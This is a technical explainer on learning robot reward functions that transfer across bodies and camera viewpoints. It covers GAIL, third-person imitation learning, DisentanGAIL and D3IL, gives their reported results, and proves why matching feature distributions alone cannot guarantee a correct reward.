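# Learning rewards that transfer across robot bodies and camera viewpoints

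## What does it mean for a reward to transfer between bodies and cameras?

Cross-embodiment reward learning is the problem of learning a reward function from videos of one or more bodies and then using it to train a different body (Mattson, Aribandi and Brown, 2024, *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*). The main attraction is that robots could learn from videos of humans. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) points to the vast number of tutorial videos on the web, which robots could use if the difference in bodies were overcome.

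The demonstrator is the agent in the videos, and the learner is the robot that later trains on the learned reward. They usually differ in embodiment (the body's shape, appearance, actuators, action space and dynamics) and in viewpoint (the camera's position, orientation and field of view).

A camera at the side of a table films a human hand picking up a cup and putting it on a shelf. A robot arm with a two-finger gripper must learn the same task, and its camera faces it from the front. The two recordings differ in almost every pixel, and the film of the hand doesn't show which motor commands would make the gripper do the same thing. But a person watching both could easily tell when the cup was on the shelf. A reward that transfers would give the two finished scenes the same score, and score both higher than scenes where the cup is still on the table.

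### Rewards, policies and demonstrations

In reinforcement learning an agent improves by trial and error. At each time step it receives an observation (here, a camera image), takes an action (a command to its motors) and collects a number, the reward. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy. Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Unified Robot Learning*, give the standard objective, a discounted sum of rewards over a trial:

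J = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The discount γ, normally between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight, and E is the average over the trials that the policy and the environment together produce. Training changes the policy to raise J, so the reward function determines what the robot learns to do.

For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that function down. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng give the example of driving, where a programmer would have to specify exactly how to trade off the different things a driver cares about. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define inverse reinforcement learning as inferring a reward function that explains an expert's demonstrations.

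Requiring a reward to explain the observed behaviour is a weak condition, because a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls this degeneracy and identifies it as the central difficulty. For example, a reward of zero everywhere explains any demonstration, because it makes all behaviours equally good and therefore optimal. Any useful method needs a further assumption that rules such rewards out.

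Video makes the problem harder because it doesn't record the demonstrator's actions. Ordinary imitation learning needs those actions, since it trains a policy to give them high probability. Even a perfect record of the muscle commands in a human hand would not run on a gripper. A reward computed from images alone needs neither the demonstrator's actions nor a translation of them into robot actions.

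### Invariance and task sensitivity

Some notation helps to say what such a reward must do. Write an observation as

o = g(b, w, v)

where b is the state of the body (which body it is and what pose it is in), w is the state of the surrounding world (where the cup and the shelf are) and v is the viewpoint. The function g is the camera: it turns these three things into an image. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Know Thyself*, use nearly the same decomposition for a fixed camera, with an image as a function of robot state and world state. The learner sees only o. It never receives b, w and v separately.

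Invariance is the requirement that the reward r stay the same when only the body or the viewpoint changes:

r(g(b, w, v)) = r(g(b′, w, v′)) for all b, b′, v and v′ that can occur with w.

The last condition matters because bodies and worlds constrain each other. A cup in mid-air, for example, needs something to hold it up. Within that limit, perfect invariance is a strong requirement, because it makes the reward depend only on the world state. For each world state w, let f(w) be the reward under any one body and camera that can occur with it. Every other possible choice must give the same reward, so r(o) = f(w).

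Task sensitivity requires the reward to change when task progress changes. Let p(w) measure how far the goal has been achieved, from 0 with the cup on the table to 1 with the cup on the shelf. Then a fully sensitive reward satisfies f(w) > f(w′) whenever p(w) > p(w′). A weaker version only separates success from everything else, with a reward of 1 when the cup is on the shelf and 0 before that. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that a signal at the end of the task doesn't show whether the latest movement helped, did nothing or undid earlier progress. This problem is worst in long tasks, because a robot that has just started learning rarely reaches the end.

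A constant reward shows why both requirements are necessary. Let r(o) = c for every image. The reward stays the same when the gripper replaces the hand or the front camera replaces the side one, so it is perfectly invariant. But over a trial of fixed length, J equals c(1 + γ + γ² + …) whatever the robot does, so training has nothing to improve. If success ends the trial early and c is positive, the robot collects more reward by never finishing the task. A test of invariance alone therefore cannot distinguish a good reward from a useless one.

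Raw pixel comparison has the opposite problem. Suppose the reward is the negative pixel-by-pixel distance between the robot's current image and the last frame of the human video. Moving the cup changes this reward, but so does moving the arm, which covers far more of the image. Hu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the robot arm frequently dominated a similar pixel-based objective, even with a single robot and a single camera. The planner then often picked actions that matched the arm's position in the goal image and neglected the object it was supposed to move. A reward has leakage when it depends on features of the body or viewpoint that are irrelevant to the goal.

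No reward computed from one image can always meet both requirements, because g loses information. If the gripper blocks the front camera's view of the shelf, a cup resting on the shelf and a cup held just above it may produce identical images, and any function of the image must give them the same reward. The first and last frames could also look the same if the task were to take the cup down, wipe the shelf and put the cup back. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat progress as a hidden quantity that depends on the history of the task, and many of the methods in their survey take a sequence of frames as input. For those methods, o stands for a short video, and the two requirements keep the same form.

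### Four differences between bodies

The "embodiment gap" that researchers often treat as a single thing includes at least four differences, each of which requires something different of a reward.

Appearance is the simplest difference. Skin and metal look different, and a network trained only on images of hands may give arbitrary outputs for images of grippers. A reward should ignore this difference in essentially every task. Appearance can also change while the body stays the same, as when somebody repaints the robot or dims the lights. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) classes changes in lighting or object appearance on the same robot as a separate problem, so a reward that handles those changes is only weak evidence of transfer to a new body.

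A body's shape and reach affect what it can do. Domae and colleagues give the example of the instruction "lift the cup," where a hand with a different number of fingers may need a different grasp and pattern of contact to succeed, although the goal is the same. A reward should ignore how many fingers are on the cup, but it cannot enable a robot to reach a shelf that is too far away. Shape also affects which world states occur, since a gripper that pinches the cup by its rim may carry it at a tilt that no human hand produced in the videos.

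Dynamics and speed concern how a body moves in response to commands. The same commanded displacement can have different physical effects on two robots, and training a model to handle new colours does not prepare it for that difference. *Policy Transfer across Visual and Dynamics Domain Gaps via Iterative Grounding* (Zhang, Zhong and Lee, 2021) separates the visual gap from the dynamics gap for this reason, and reports that earlier policy transfer methods either handled only one of the two at a time or failed when the gap was large. Speed by itself does not alter any single frame. A cup halfway to the shelf looks much the same in a slow lift as in a fast one. But differences in speed cause errors when a method uses elapsed time as a proxy for progress. The reward should ignore speed unless the task has a deadline.

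Rewards are hardest to transfer when different bodies need different strategies for the same task. Zakka and colleagues built a simulated task in which agents sweep three pieces of debris into a target zone. A long stick can sweep all three at once, while a short stick or a gripper often has to move them one at a time. On average, the gripper's demonstrations took about 2.3 times as long as the long stick's, and the short stick's took about 1.7 times as long.

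The equation for invariance does not cover new strategies, because it holds w fixed and varies the body, whereas a new strategy takes the world through different states. The short stick may leave one block in the zone and two outside, an arrangement that may be rare or absent in the long stick's videos. Similarly, if the gripper cannot lift the cup to the shelf in one motion, it may have to set the cup down on a ledge and grasp it again by the handle. When only the outcome matters, a reward should accept that detour, so f(w) has to be sensible for a cup on a ledge even though the human never put one there. Erasing every trace of the hand from the images would not supply the information needed to score that state.

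### When the body is part of the goal

Some goals do concern the robot's body. A person may want the robot to grip the cup gently, keep its elbow away from a lamp, or finish with the gripper well clear of the shelf. If w covers only the cup and the shelf, a reward that depends only on w would miss all of these.

The planning cost that Hu and colleagues use makes the choice explicit. In the present notation, and with a subscript "goal" for the target, it is

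cost = λ‖b − b_goal‖ + ‖o_w − o_w,goal‖

where o_w is the image with the robot's pixels masked out. The first term compares bodies through a quantity that all the robots share, such as the position of the tip of the arm, and the second compares the rest of the scene. With λ = 0 only the world counts, which suits goal images that contain no robot, or a human in the robot's place. A larger λ makes the pose of the body matter.

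Someone still has to choose λ, and a body term only works for quantities that both bodies have and the system can measure. Fingertip position meets that condition for a hand and a gripper. Grip force is harder to measure from video, because a hand closing on a rigid cup may look the same whether the person squeezes hard or barely holds on. Gentleness may therefore have to come from a force sensor or from a rule that a programmer adds to the learned reward. Invariance is thus always relative to a goal. The designer first decides which features of the body are irrelevant to that goal, and the reward should be invariant only to those features.

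### Why transfer a reward and not a policy?

The alternative is to transfer the behaviour itself. *CEI* (2026) does this between a parallel gripper and a dexterous hand. Given a demonstration by one of them, it generates a corresponding sequence of observations and actions for the other, from the same starting state. When the conversion works, the new robot can copy the resulting examples directly. But the generated actions have to suit the new body, and the more the two robots' strategies differ, the less of the demonstration can be converted.

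Mehta and colleagues describe the aim of cross-embodiment transfer as keeping the intended outcome in the environment while adapting how it is achieved. A reward over outcomes fits this aim closely because it doesn't specify which actions to take. The idea is as old as the field. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's view that the reward, rather than the policy, is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". However, this claim is about the true reward. A learned reward may fall well short of it, and Mattson and colleagues note that rewards learned from demonstrations are often entangled with the dynamics.

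The drawback of transferring only a reward is that the learner must still work out how to act. In Zakka and colleagues' method, any agent can use the same reward function, but each must run its own reinforcement learning because its actions and dynamics differ. On a physical robot, that can mean many failed attempts, some of which break objects such as cups. Exploration also takes the robot into scenes that no successful demonstration contains, and if the reward is mistakenly high in one of them, training will steer the policy towards it.

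Planning can replace some of the exploration if the predictions are accurate enough. Hu and colleagues use a model that predicts the images that would follow from many candidate action sequences. The planner selects the sequence with the best score, and the robot executes its first action before planning again. The model has two parts, one for how the robot moves and one for how the world responds. Because the robot part can come from a known description of the machine, Hu and colleagues could train the world part on a five-joint WidowX arm and use it on a seven-joint Franka arm without collecting new data. This worked for pushing and pick-and-place on a tabletop, and it required the robot's geometry and a calibrated camera.

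A reward can come from a general-purpose model instead of demonstrations of the particular task. These models are large vision-language models, which process images and text together, trained or prompted to judge robot executions across many tasks. *TOPReward* (2026) uses the probability that an existing model assigns to the answer "true" when asked whether the task is complete, while *RoboReward* (2026) fine-tunes a model to grade whole executions from 1 to 5. In a comparison of 22 models, the fine-tuned *RoboReward* model had the lowest average error, 0.665 points, but its error on data from one two-armed robot was 1.394 points. Its broad training had therefore not made its judgements equally reliable for every robot body.

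## Can adversarial training hide the demonstrator's identity from the reward?

In simple simulations, adversarial training can produce a reward that depends much less on who gave the demonstration. The approach builds on *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016), which was designed for demonstrations from the learner's own body and point of view.

### Using a classifier as a reward

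GAIL trains two networks in alternation. One is the learner's policy. The other is a discriminator, a classifier that estimates whether an observation came from the demonstrator or from the learner. Let D(o) be its estimated probability that observation o came from the demonstrator. Training adjusts the discriminator to maximise

E_demo[ log D(o) ] + E_learner[ log(1 − D(o)) ]

where the first average runs over the demonstrations and the second over the learner's current behaviour. The learner then receives a reward that rises with D(o). The later methods in this section use

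r(o) = log D(o) − log(1 − D(o)).

With natural logarithms, an observation with D(o) = 0.9 gets a reward of about 2.2, one with D(o) = 0.5 gets 0, and one with D(o) = 0.1 gets about −2.2. Reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards observations with higher rewards. The discriminator then trains on the new behaviour, and the cycle repeats. The original GAIL classifies state-action pairs, but the same scheme works on images alone.

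Ho and Ermon connect this procedure to inverse reinforcement learning through the occupancy measure, the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits. They prove that if one infers a reward with no restriction on its form and then optimises it, the resulting policy has exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. Exact matching is impractical with a finite set of demonstrations, because the learner could then never enter a state that the demonstrations miss. GAIL therefore penalises the mismatch more smoothly.

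Once the learner's behaviour matches the demonstrator's, the best possible discriminator outputs D(o) = 0.5 everywhere, which makes the reward 0 everywhere. GAIL therefore gives a useful reward only while the learner still behaves differently from the demonstrator, so a new robot generally needs its own round of adversarial training.

### Why a different body breaks the method

For any fixed pair of behaviours, the best possible discriminator is

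D*(o) = p_demo(o) / ( p_demo(o) + p_learner(o) )

where p_demo and p_learner are the probabilities of seeing o in each set of recordings. Suppose the demonstrator is a human hand and the learner is a gripper. No image of a gripper occurs in the human videos, so p_demo(o) = 0 and D*(o) = 0 for every image that the learner can produce. A network could achieve this by detecting metal, without ever locating the cup. The gripper then earns about the same very low reward whether the cup is on the shelf or on the floor.

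Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever (2017), in *Third-Person Imitation Learning*, expected GAIL to fail for this reason whenever the demonstrator and learner act in different environments. To prevent this, they make the discriminator work from an embedding (a vector that a neural network computes from an image) and remove from that embedding whatever identifies the domain. A domain here is a set of observations that share one embodiment and viewpoint.

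### The parts of Third-Person Imitation Learning

The system has three networks besides the policy. A feature extractor F turns each image into an embedding, z_t = F(o_t). An expert classifier C uses embeddings to estimate whether the images show expert behaviour. A domain classifier Q uses the same embeddings to estimate which domain an image came from. Because C and Q share one feature extractor, training Q can change the embeddings that C receives.

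Stadie and colleagues start from a strict requirement, that the embedding have zero mutual information with the domain label d. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from knowing another:

I(z; d) = H(d) − H(d | z)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If half the images come from each domain, H(d) is 1 bit. A mutual information of 1 then means that the embedding always reveals the domain, and 0 means that it reveals nothing about it. Since this quantity is hard to compute for images, the method substitutes the error of Q. Researchers call this domain confusion: the feature extractor trains to make the domain classifier wrong.

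With y as the label for expert behaviour, the full objective is

max over π, min over F, C and Q of Σ [ CE( C(z_t, z_{t+n}), y ) + λ CE( Q(G(z_t)), d ) ]

CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as a classifier gives less probability to the correct label. Maximizing over the policy π trains the learner to behave so that C cannot tell it from the expert.

G is the gradient-reversal layer, and it resolves a conflict in the formula. Q should get better at identifying the domain, but F should make that harder. Neural networks train by computing how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, working backwards from the output, and then changing the weights to lower it. G passes the embedding to Q unchanged. On the way back, it flips the sign of the gradient before it reaches F. One training step therefore improves Q, while F moves in the direction

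−( ∇L_C − λ∇L_Q )

where L_C and L_Q are the errors of the two classifiers. F reduces the error of the expert classifier and increases that of the domain classifier, and the weight λ sets how much the second aim counts.

The expert classifier receives two images, n time steps apart, because one frame is often not enough to judge the quality of behaviour. A point far from its target may have started there by bad luck, but two frames show whether it is getting closer. Klein, Singla and Weinberger (2023), in *Active Third-Person Imitation Learning*, cite a clearer case from earlier work, in which the task is to run clockwise around a circle. An agent running the wrong way visits all the same positions, so single frames cannot reveal the mistake.

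Finally, the method needs footage of failure in the demonstrator's domain. Without it, every image from that domain would show an expert and every image from the learner's domain would not, so y and d would be the same label, and F would have to preserve and remove the same information. Adding videos of a hand dropping the cup makes the labels differ, and C must then separate good from bad behaviour by the same hand. The training data still lack successful behaviour by the learner labelled as expert, so the method relies on the distinction it learned between good and bad hand videos carrying over to the gripper.

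The training loop runs as follows.

1. Collect successful and failed runs in the demonstrator's domain, and label each with y and d. Initialise F, C, Q and the policy.
2. Draw a sample of these runs, record new runs by the learner, and shuffle them together.
3. For each time t, compute z_t and z_{t+4}, and update F, C and Q on the combined loss with the gradient reversed between Q and F.
4. Record further runs by the learner. Reward each step with the probability, according to C, that its two frames came from an expert.
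5. Improve the policy with TRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. Return to step 2.

Elsewhere in the paper, the reward is the negative logarithm of the probability that the frames came from the learner. Both versions rank frames in the same order, but the gaps between their scores differ.

### What the 2017 experiments showed

Stadie and colleagues tested the method on three tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In the first, a point moves to a target on a plane, and the domains differ in target colour and camera angle. In the second, called reacher, a two-joint arm moves its tip to a target. The arm lengths, camera angle and target colour change, and the new angle turns the background from mostly grey to about 30 percent black. The camera angle differs by about 40 degrees in both tasks. In the third, inverted pendulum, the agent must balance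 a pole, and only the pole's colour changes.

The learner reached reasonable policies on all three tasks, averaged over five trials. Training was unstable at first, which Stadie and colleagues attribute to domain confusion disrupting the learned reward, but outcomes later varied much less. Removing the domain confusion loss badly hurt performance on every task, while adding the second frame helped only marginally. The best gap between frames differed by task. A very short gap shows too little change, and a long one did worse than a single static frame, but a gap of four frames worked well on all three.

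The sweep over λ showed a trade-off between removing leakage and preserving task sensitivity. When λ was too low, learning slowed and the embedding still depended on the domain, but when it was too high, training destroyed information so fast that C could no longer recover an accurate reward.

Stadie and colleagues also concluded from the domain classifier's accuracy during training that the features were domain-agnostic. This is limited evidence, because F was trained to make that classifier fail, and a different classifier might still have identified the domain from the same embedding. A better check would be to freeze F and train a new classifier on its output. Even if every classifier failed, the embeddings from the two domains would match only as whole distributions. A half-finished task in one domain might still not match a half-finished task in the other.

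Stadie and colleagues trained policies at a range of differences in camera angle and compared the final reward after 20 epochs. On the point task, the reward changed roughly linearly with the angle. It would have stayed constant if the method had made viewpoint irrelevant. On reacher, the reward varied more erratically. On the pendulum, the method failed completely when the camera angle changed. Stadie and colleagues think that without a target in the scene, too little information survived in the domain-invariant embedding.

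They compared the third-person method with three alternatives. Reinforcement learning with the true reward and full state information served as a reference. Ordinary GAIL with demonstrations from the learner's own perspective did better than the third-person method, as expected, but the latter remained competitive. A policy trained on first-person data failed completely when they applied it in the other environment. The results are learning curves on different reward scales, so they don't give a single figure for how much the change of domain reduced performance.

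Klein and colleagues instead use discriminators for a fixed set of camera positions, and the learner chooses which position to watch each demonstration from. Their example is a kitchen robot learning to chop vegetables, where a side view shows how the knife moves and a front view shows where the fingers are. They prove that the learner achieves the expert's performance if it exactly matches the expert's average features in every view, provided that the reward is a linear function of some underlying features and the views are linear transformations that together preserve all those features. The guarantee does not extend to nonlinear rewards in general. This approach avoids forcing all views into one invariant embedding, which is attractive when a single view leaves out something important. But it still compares the learner with the expert in each view, so it does not correct for differences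 between their bodies that are visible from every side.

### How much domain information should the embedding keep?

Cetin and Celiktutan (2021), in *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints*, argue against reducing the mutual information between the embedding and the domain to zero. While the learner is still bad at the task, progress predicts the domain, because the expert's images usually show more progress. An embedding that contains no information about the domain therefore can't encode progress either.

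Their toy example shows this with exact numbers. Each observation consists of two bits. The bit x is 1 in the expert's domain and 0 in the learner's, and the bit y is 1 when the agent is at the target. The data contain four expert runs and four learner runs of three steps each. The expert is at the target in 8 of its 12 observations, and the learner in 2 of 12. The expert therefore produced 4/5 of the observations at the target, compared with 1/2 of all observations, so y alone gives about 0.2 bits of information about the domain. Limiting the embedding to zero bits of information about the domain forces it to discard y, the only thing the reward needs.

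Adding footage of the expert failing does not remove the difficulty. Progress would be independent of domain only if the learner succeeded exactly as often as the expert does in the combined footage, and the learner's success rate changes throughout training. Stadie and colleagues never fully enforce the limit on domain information. They penalise it with a fixed weight, λ, which is why their method can learn at all and probably also why it is sensitive to λ.

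Cetin and Celiktutan's system, DisentanGAIL, replaces that penalty with two separate limits. For expert demonstrations and current learner behaviour, the embedding may carry up to 0.99 bits about the domain. This high limit leaves room for information about task progress but still prevents the discriminator from relying on appearance alone. For recordings in which neither agent attempts the task, such as random movements, the limit is 0.001 bits. These recordings should show similar levels of progress in both domains, so whatever distinguishes them must be irrelevant to the task. That assumption could fail for very different bodies, because a long arm moving at random may knock an object towards the goal more often than a short one.

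A neural network, called the statistics network, estimates the mutual information. If it settles temporarily on a poor solution, the feature extractor can encode the domain in a form that the network does not detect, so the estimate falls although the embedding still identifies the domain. Cetin and Celiktutan call this *domain information disguising*. To counter it, they train two statistics networks and use the higher estimate. They also limit how sharply the discriminator's output can vary with the embedding, which makes the discriminator less able to exploit small hidden signals. When body and appearance both differed, removing both safeguards lowered the score from 0.860 to 0.763 on reacher and from 0.918 to 0.750 on the pendulum, where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the expert's performance.

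They also re-tested the 2017 method and put its domain confusion loss into their own system. The table gives average scores over five runs. In the pusher and striker tasks, a seven-joint arm pushes an item or strikes a ball to a target. The demonstrator has different proportions and colours, which make it look like a very simplified human.

| Method | Reacher, same domain | Reacher, different body and appearance | Pendulum, same domain | Pendulum, different body and appearance | Pusher | Striker |
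|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-Person Imitation Learning | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.25 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| The same, with five times the experience | 0.68 | 0.63 | 1.02 | 0.31 | – | – |
| DisentanGAIL without any protection | 0.99 | 0.19 | 1.02 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| DisentanGAIL with domain confusion | 0.89 | 0.52 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| DisentanGAIL with information limits | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.02 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

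The 2017 method did poorly on reacher even when the domains were identical, so much of its shortfall came from slow learning rather than failed transfer. In the newer system, domain confusion raised the reacher score from 0.19 to 0.52 when body and appearance differed, and the information limits raised it further to 0.86. The unprotected discriminator did not always collapse. It reached 0.68 on the pendulum, perhaps because the discriminator gives some useful reward before it becomes perfect.

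The results of tightening the first limit support the argument against zero information. With both differences present, a limit of 0.01 bits lowered the scores to 0.576 on reacher and 0.630 on the pendulum. Intermediate limits had less effect, and on reacher a limit of 0.75 bits did slightly better than 0.99.

To see what the embedding contained, Cetin and Celiktutan matched each learner image with the expert image whose embedding was closest. On reacher, the matched images shared the position of the arm's tip but not necessarily the angles of the individual links. On pusher and striker, they shared the positions of the object and the hand. With domain confusion, the matches were harder to interpret and often seemed to depend on the agent's overall appearance. The scores were lower for locomotion, at 0.749 for a hopping robot and 0.712 for a running one. Those tasks require a continuing pattern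 of movement, and it is less clear which parts of it a different body should copy.

### Checking the embedding by rebuilding the image

Adversarial domain confusion remained the basis of new methods in 2023. Choi, Chae and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning with Visual Observation*, argue that the 2017 method and DisentanGAIL both leave domain information in the embedding and lose information that the reward needs. They plotted embeddings for a two-link arm as demonstrator and a three-link arm as learner. With the 2017 method, random movements by the two arms formed separate groups, although they should overlap if the embedding holds no domain information. With DisentanGAIL, the learner's random movements lay well apart from the expert's behaviour, even though some random movements resemble good ones. Such plots compress many dimensions into two and can mislead. In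 a more direct check of the 2017 method, they trained a network to rebuild images from the method's embedding for a tilted camera, and the results were badly distorted.

Their system, D3IL, computes two embeddings from each observation of four consecutive frames, one meant to contain only the domain and the other only the behaviour. It uses classifiers like those in the earlier methods to remove behaviour information from the domain embedding and domain information from the behaviour embedding. An image generator then combines the two embeddings. In the cup example, it would take the domain from a gripper image and the behaviour from a hand video, and generate a gripper doing what the hand did.

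This recombination lets the system detect errors in several ways. Combining the two embeddings of one image should reproduce that image, so together they must keep all of its information. If the system swaps the domains of a hand image and a gripper image, extracts embeddings from the generated images and swaps back, it should recover the originals. The behaviour embedding should also stay the same after the swap, because if it contained traces of the gripper, it would change when the generated image showed a hand.

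For a three-link demonstrator and a two-link learner, Choi and colleagues added the components one at a time. Average return (closer to zero is better) was −10.7 with basic adversarial training and −6.0 after they added the reconstruction checks. The double swap of images raised it to −3.0. Requiring similar average embeddings for similar data raised it to −2.8, and requiring the embeddings to stay the same after the swap raised it to −2.6. Most of the gain came from making the embeddings retain enough information to rebuild the image. Removing more domain information at the end added little on this task, although the order in which they added the components may affect how much each one appears to contribute.

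D3IL also trains a new discriminator for the reward, because the classifier inside the feature system was trained to separate expert behaviour from random movement, and a half-trained policy produces neither. On one arm task, using that classifier as the reward lowered the return from −4.3 to −11.9. The new discriminator compares the learner's current behaviour with generated images of the expert in the learner's domain. The feature extractor stays fixed during this stage, so it cannot adapt when the learner reaches scenes unlike those the extractor was trained on.

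### Harder tests and larger differences between bodies

Choi and colleagues made the pendulum and reacher tasks harder than in the earlier work. A pendulum episode lasted 1,000 steps instead of 50, and the reacher target appeared at one of 16 positions instead of staying fixed. D3IL outperformed both older methods by a large margin when the number of joints, the colours or the camera angle changed. On some tasks the older methods improved at first and then got worse. Cetin and Celiktutan's scores would not have shown such a decline, because each score is the best performance reached so far.

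The two papers also report conflicting results on the easy versions of these tasks. Choi and colleagues found that both older methods did well on them, but Cetin and Celiktutan report mostly low scores for the 2017 method. Differences in implementation could explain this, and they make it risky to rank the methods by scores from different papers.

D3IL also transferred between a cart that balances a pole by sliding and a pendulum that applies torque at its pivot, though it did not fully match reinforcement learning with the true reward. In the most striking test, the demonstrator was a simple moving point in a U-shaped maze and the learner was a four-legged "ant" robot. The ant reached the goal after about a million time steps, while the older imitation methods and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with the true reward failed. However, all the imitation methods in this test received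 a bonus for reaching the goal, on top of the learned reward. The experiment therefore shows that the learned reward helped the ant find its way through the maze, but not that the videos alone were enough to define success.

Tests of these three methods showed robustness to particular changes of colour, camera angle, joint count and body shape, one pair of domains at a time. All the tests were simulations with small images, mostly of isolated machines against plain backgrounds, and none used videos of real people or a physical robot. The training data always included images of the learner's own body, so the tests did not show whether the rewards work for a held-out embodiment, meaning a body absent from that data.

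One of D3IL's failures came from gaps in the demonstrations, not from differences in appearance or embodiment. Choi and colleagues used the same cart and pole for two tasks, balancing a pole that starts upright and swinging up one that starts hanging down. Swing-up demonstrations were enough to teach balancing, but no method learned the swing-up from balancing demonstrations, because almost all of them show a pole that is already upright. They contain no examples of good behaviour for a hanging pole, and hiding the demonstrator's identity cannot supply them.

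## Why is matching feature distributions not enough?

Domain confusion matches the embeddings of human and robot videos only as whole distributions, but reward learning requires them to match at each level of task progress. An embedding can match the two distributions perfectly and still give every robot frame the wrong reward.

### Two kinds of alignment

Let z be the embedding of a frame, d its domain (H for human, R for robot) and y the level of task progress. For most of this section y has only two values, 1 when the cup is on the shelf and 0 when it isn't. Marginal alignment ignores y:

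P(z | d = H) = P(z | d = R)

Conditional alignment requires a match at each level of progress:

P(z | y, d = H) = P(z | y, d = R) for every y.

The overall feature distribution in a domain is a mixture of the distributions at each progress level, weighted by how often each level occurs. Different components can produce the same mixture, so matching the overall distributions of two domains does not guarantee that their features match at each progress level. Nor does matching the features at every level guarantee that the overall distributions match, because the levels may occur with different frequencies in the two domains.

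Under marginal alignment, any reward computed from z has the same distribution in both domains. A robot that almost never succeeds then collects the same average reward per frame as a skilled human. Under conditional alignment, the reward distributions for the two bodies match within finished scenes and within unfinished scenes. This is a statistical form of the invariance that a reward needs. Conditional alignment doesn't guarantee task sensitivity, since an embedding that is the same for every image satisfies both kinds of alignment.

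Marginal alignment is popular because it requires only the domain of each image, which is always known. Conditional alignment also requires the progress shown in each frame, in both domains, or a substitute for this information.

### Different success rates force errors

A short proof shows the drawback of marginal alignment. Let a be the true share of successful frames in the human footage and b the share in the robot footage. If z has the same distribution in both domains, any classifier that predicts success from z alone must predict it for the same share q of frames in each.

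The classifier can make two kinds of mistake on human frames, false successes and missed successes. The share of predicted successes differs from the true share by

q − a = (false successes) − (missed successes).

The error rate e_H is the sum of the same two quantities. Neither can be negative, so the sum is at least as large as the difference between them, and e_H ≥ |q − a|. The same reasoning gives e_R ≥ |q − b| for the robot, with the same q. Adding the two,

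e_H + e_R ≥ |q − a| + |q − b| ≥ |a − b|.

The last step holds because going from a to b by way of q cannot be shorter than going directly.

Suppose that 50% of the human frames show success but only 10% of the frames from the robot's early exploration do. If the feature distributions match, a classifier's error rates on the human and robot frames must sum to at least 0.4, however many human labels it is trained on. A classifier that is perfect on the human frames will predict success in 50 of every 100 robot frames. At most 10 of those 50 can be successes, so at least 80% of the robot frames it rewards are failures. A classifier that predicts success only 10% of the time can avoid this, but it misses at least 40 of every 50 human successes.

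The argument also applies when alignment is imperfect. Let δ be the total variation distance between the two sets of embeddings, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains assign to any one region of the embedding space. The errors then sum to at least |a − b| − δ. In the example, a perfect success classifier requires δ to be at least 0.4. With equal numbers of human and robot frames, a domain classifier could then be right 70% of the time by guessing "human" for successes and "robot" for failures. Domain confusion aims to reduce this accuracy to 50%, but the embeddings cannot reach that level on these data and still allow a perfect reward.

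For a reward that takes several frames, the proof applies only if the joint distribution of those frames matches across domains. In the method of Stadie and colleagues, the domain classifier takes one embedding at a time while the expert classifier takes two, so movement between frames can still differ across domains even if the domain classifier does no better than chance on single frames.

### The general lower bound

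Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a related result using a different measure of distance. In the present notation, it is

e_H + e_R ≥ ½ [ d_JS(Y_H, Y_R) − d_JS(Z_H, Z_R) ]²

whenever the first distance is at least as large as the second. Y_H and Y_R are the distributions of true labels in the two domains, and Z_H and Z_R are the distributions of embeddings. The Jensen–Shannon distance d_JS is the square root of

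D_JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

where M is the average of P and Q. KL(P ‖ M) is the average of log₂(P/M) over outcomes drawn from P. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap.

The proof combines three facts. Computing predictions from embeddings cannot increase the distance between the domains. Within each domain, the distance between predicted and true labels is at most the square root of the error rate. And d_JS obeys the triangle inequality, so

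d_JS(Y_H, Y_R) ≤ d_JS(Z_H, Z_R) + √e_H + √e_R.

Rearranging and squaring gives the bound, since (√e_H + √e_R)² is never more than 2(e_H + e_R).

For success rates of 50% and 10%, d_JS(Y_H, Y_R) is about 0.38. With perfectly matched embeddings, the bound is therefore only about 0.07, much weaker than the 0.4 from the direct argument. Zhao and colleagues note that their bound is not necessarily the tightest. They also show that it still holds when each domain has its own encoder, as long as both domains share one classifier. This matters in robotics, where separate networks for human and robot images might look like an easy solution.

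*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends the result from two classes to any number, which would cover a reward that distinguishes several stages of a task. The result also holds when the domain classifier receives the predicted label along with the embedding, so predicted labels cannot replace true ones.

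Zhao and colleagues looked for the effect in image recognition, using three collections of digit images, each with different digit frequencies. They trained a network with gradient reversal, as in third-person imitation. Accuracy on the new collection rose within the first 10 iterations and then gradually fell, while training accuracy on the original collection kept increasing. This pattern fits the theory, but overtraining could also contribute to it in other ways.

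### Success and failure can trade places

Equal success rates remove the bound, but they don't make marginal alignment safe. Suppose that half the frames in each domain show success, and that the encoder places every frame in one of two regions of the embedding space, A or B:

| | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Success | A | B |
| Failure | B | A |

Each domain has half its frames in A and half in B, so the distributions match exactly and no domain classifier can beat chance. A success classifier trained on the human labels learns that A means success, which is correct for every human frame but wrong for every robot frame, so reinforcement learning on this reward would train the gripper to keep the cup off the shelf.

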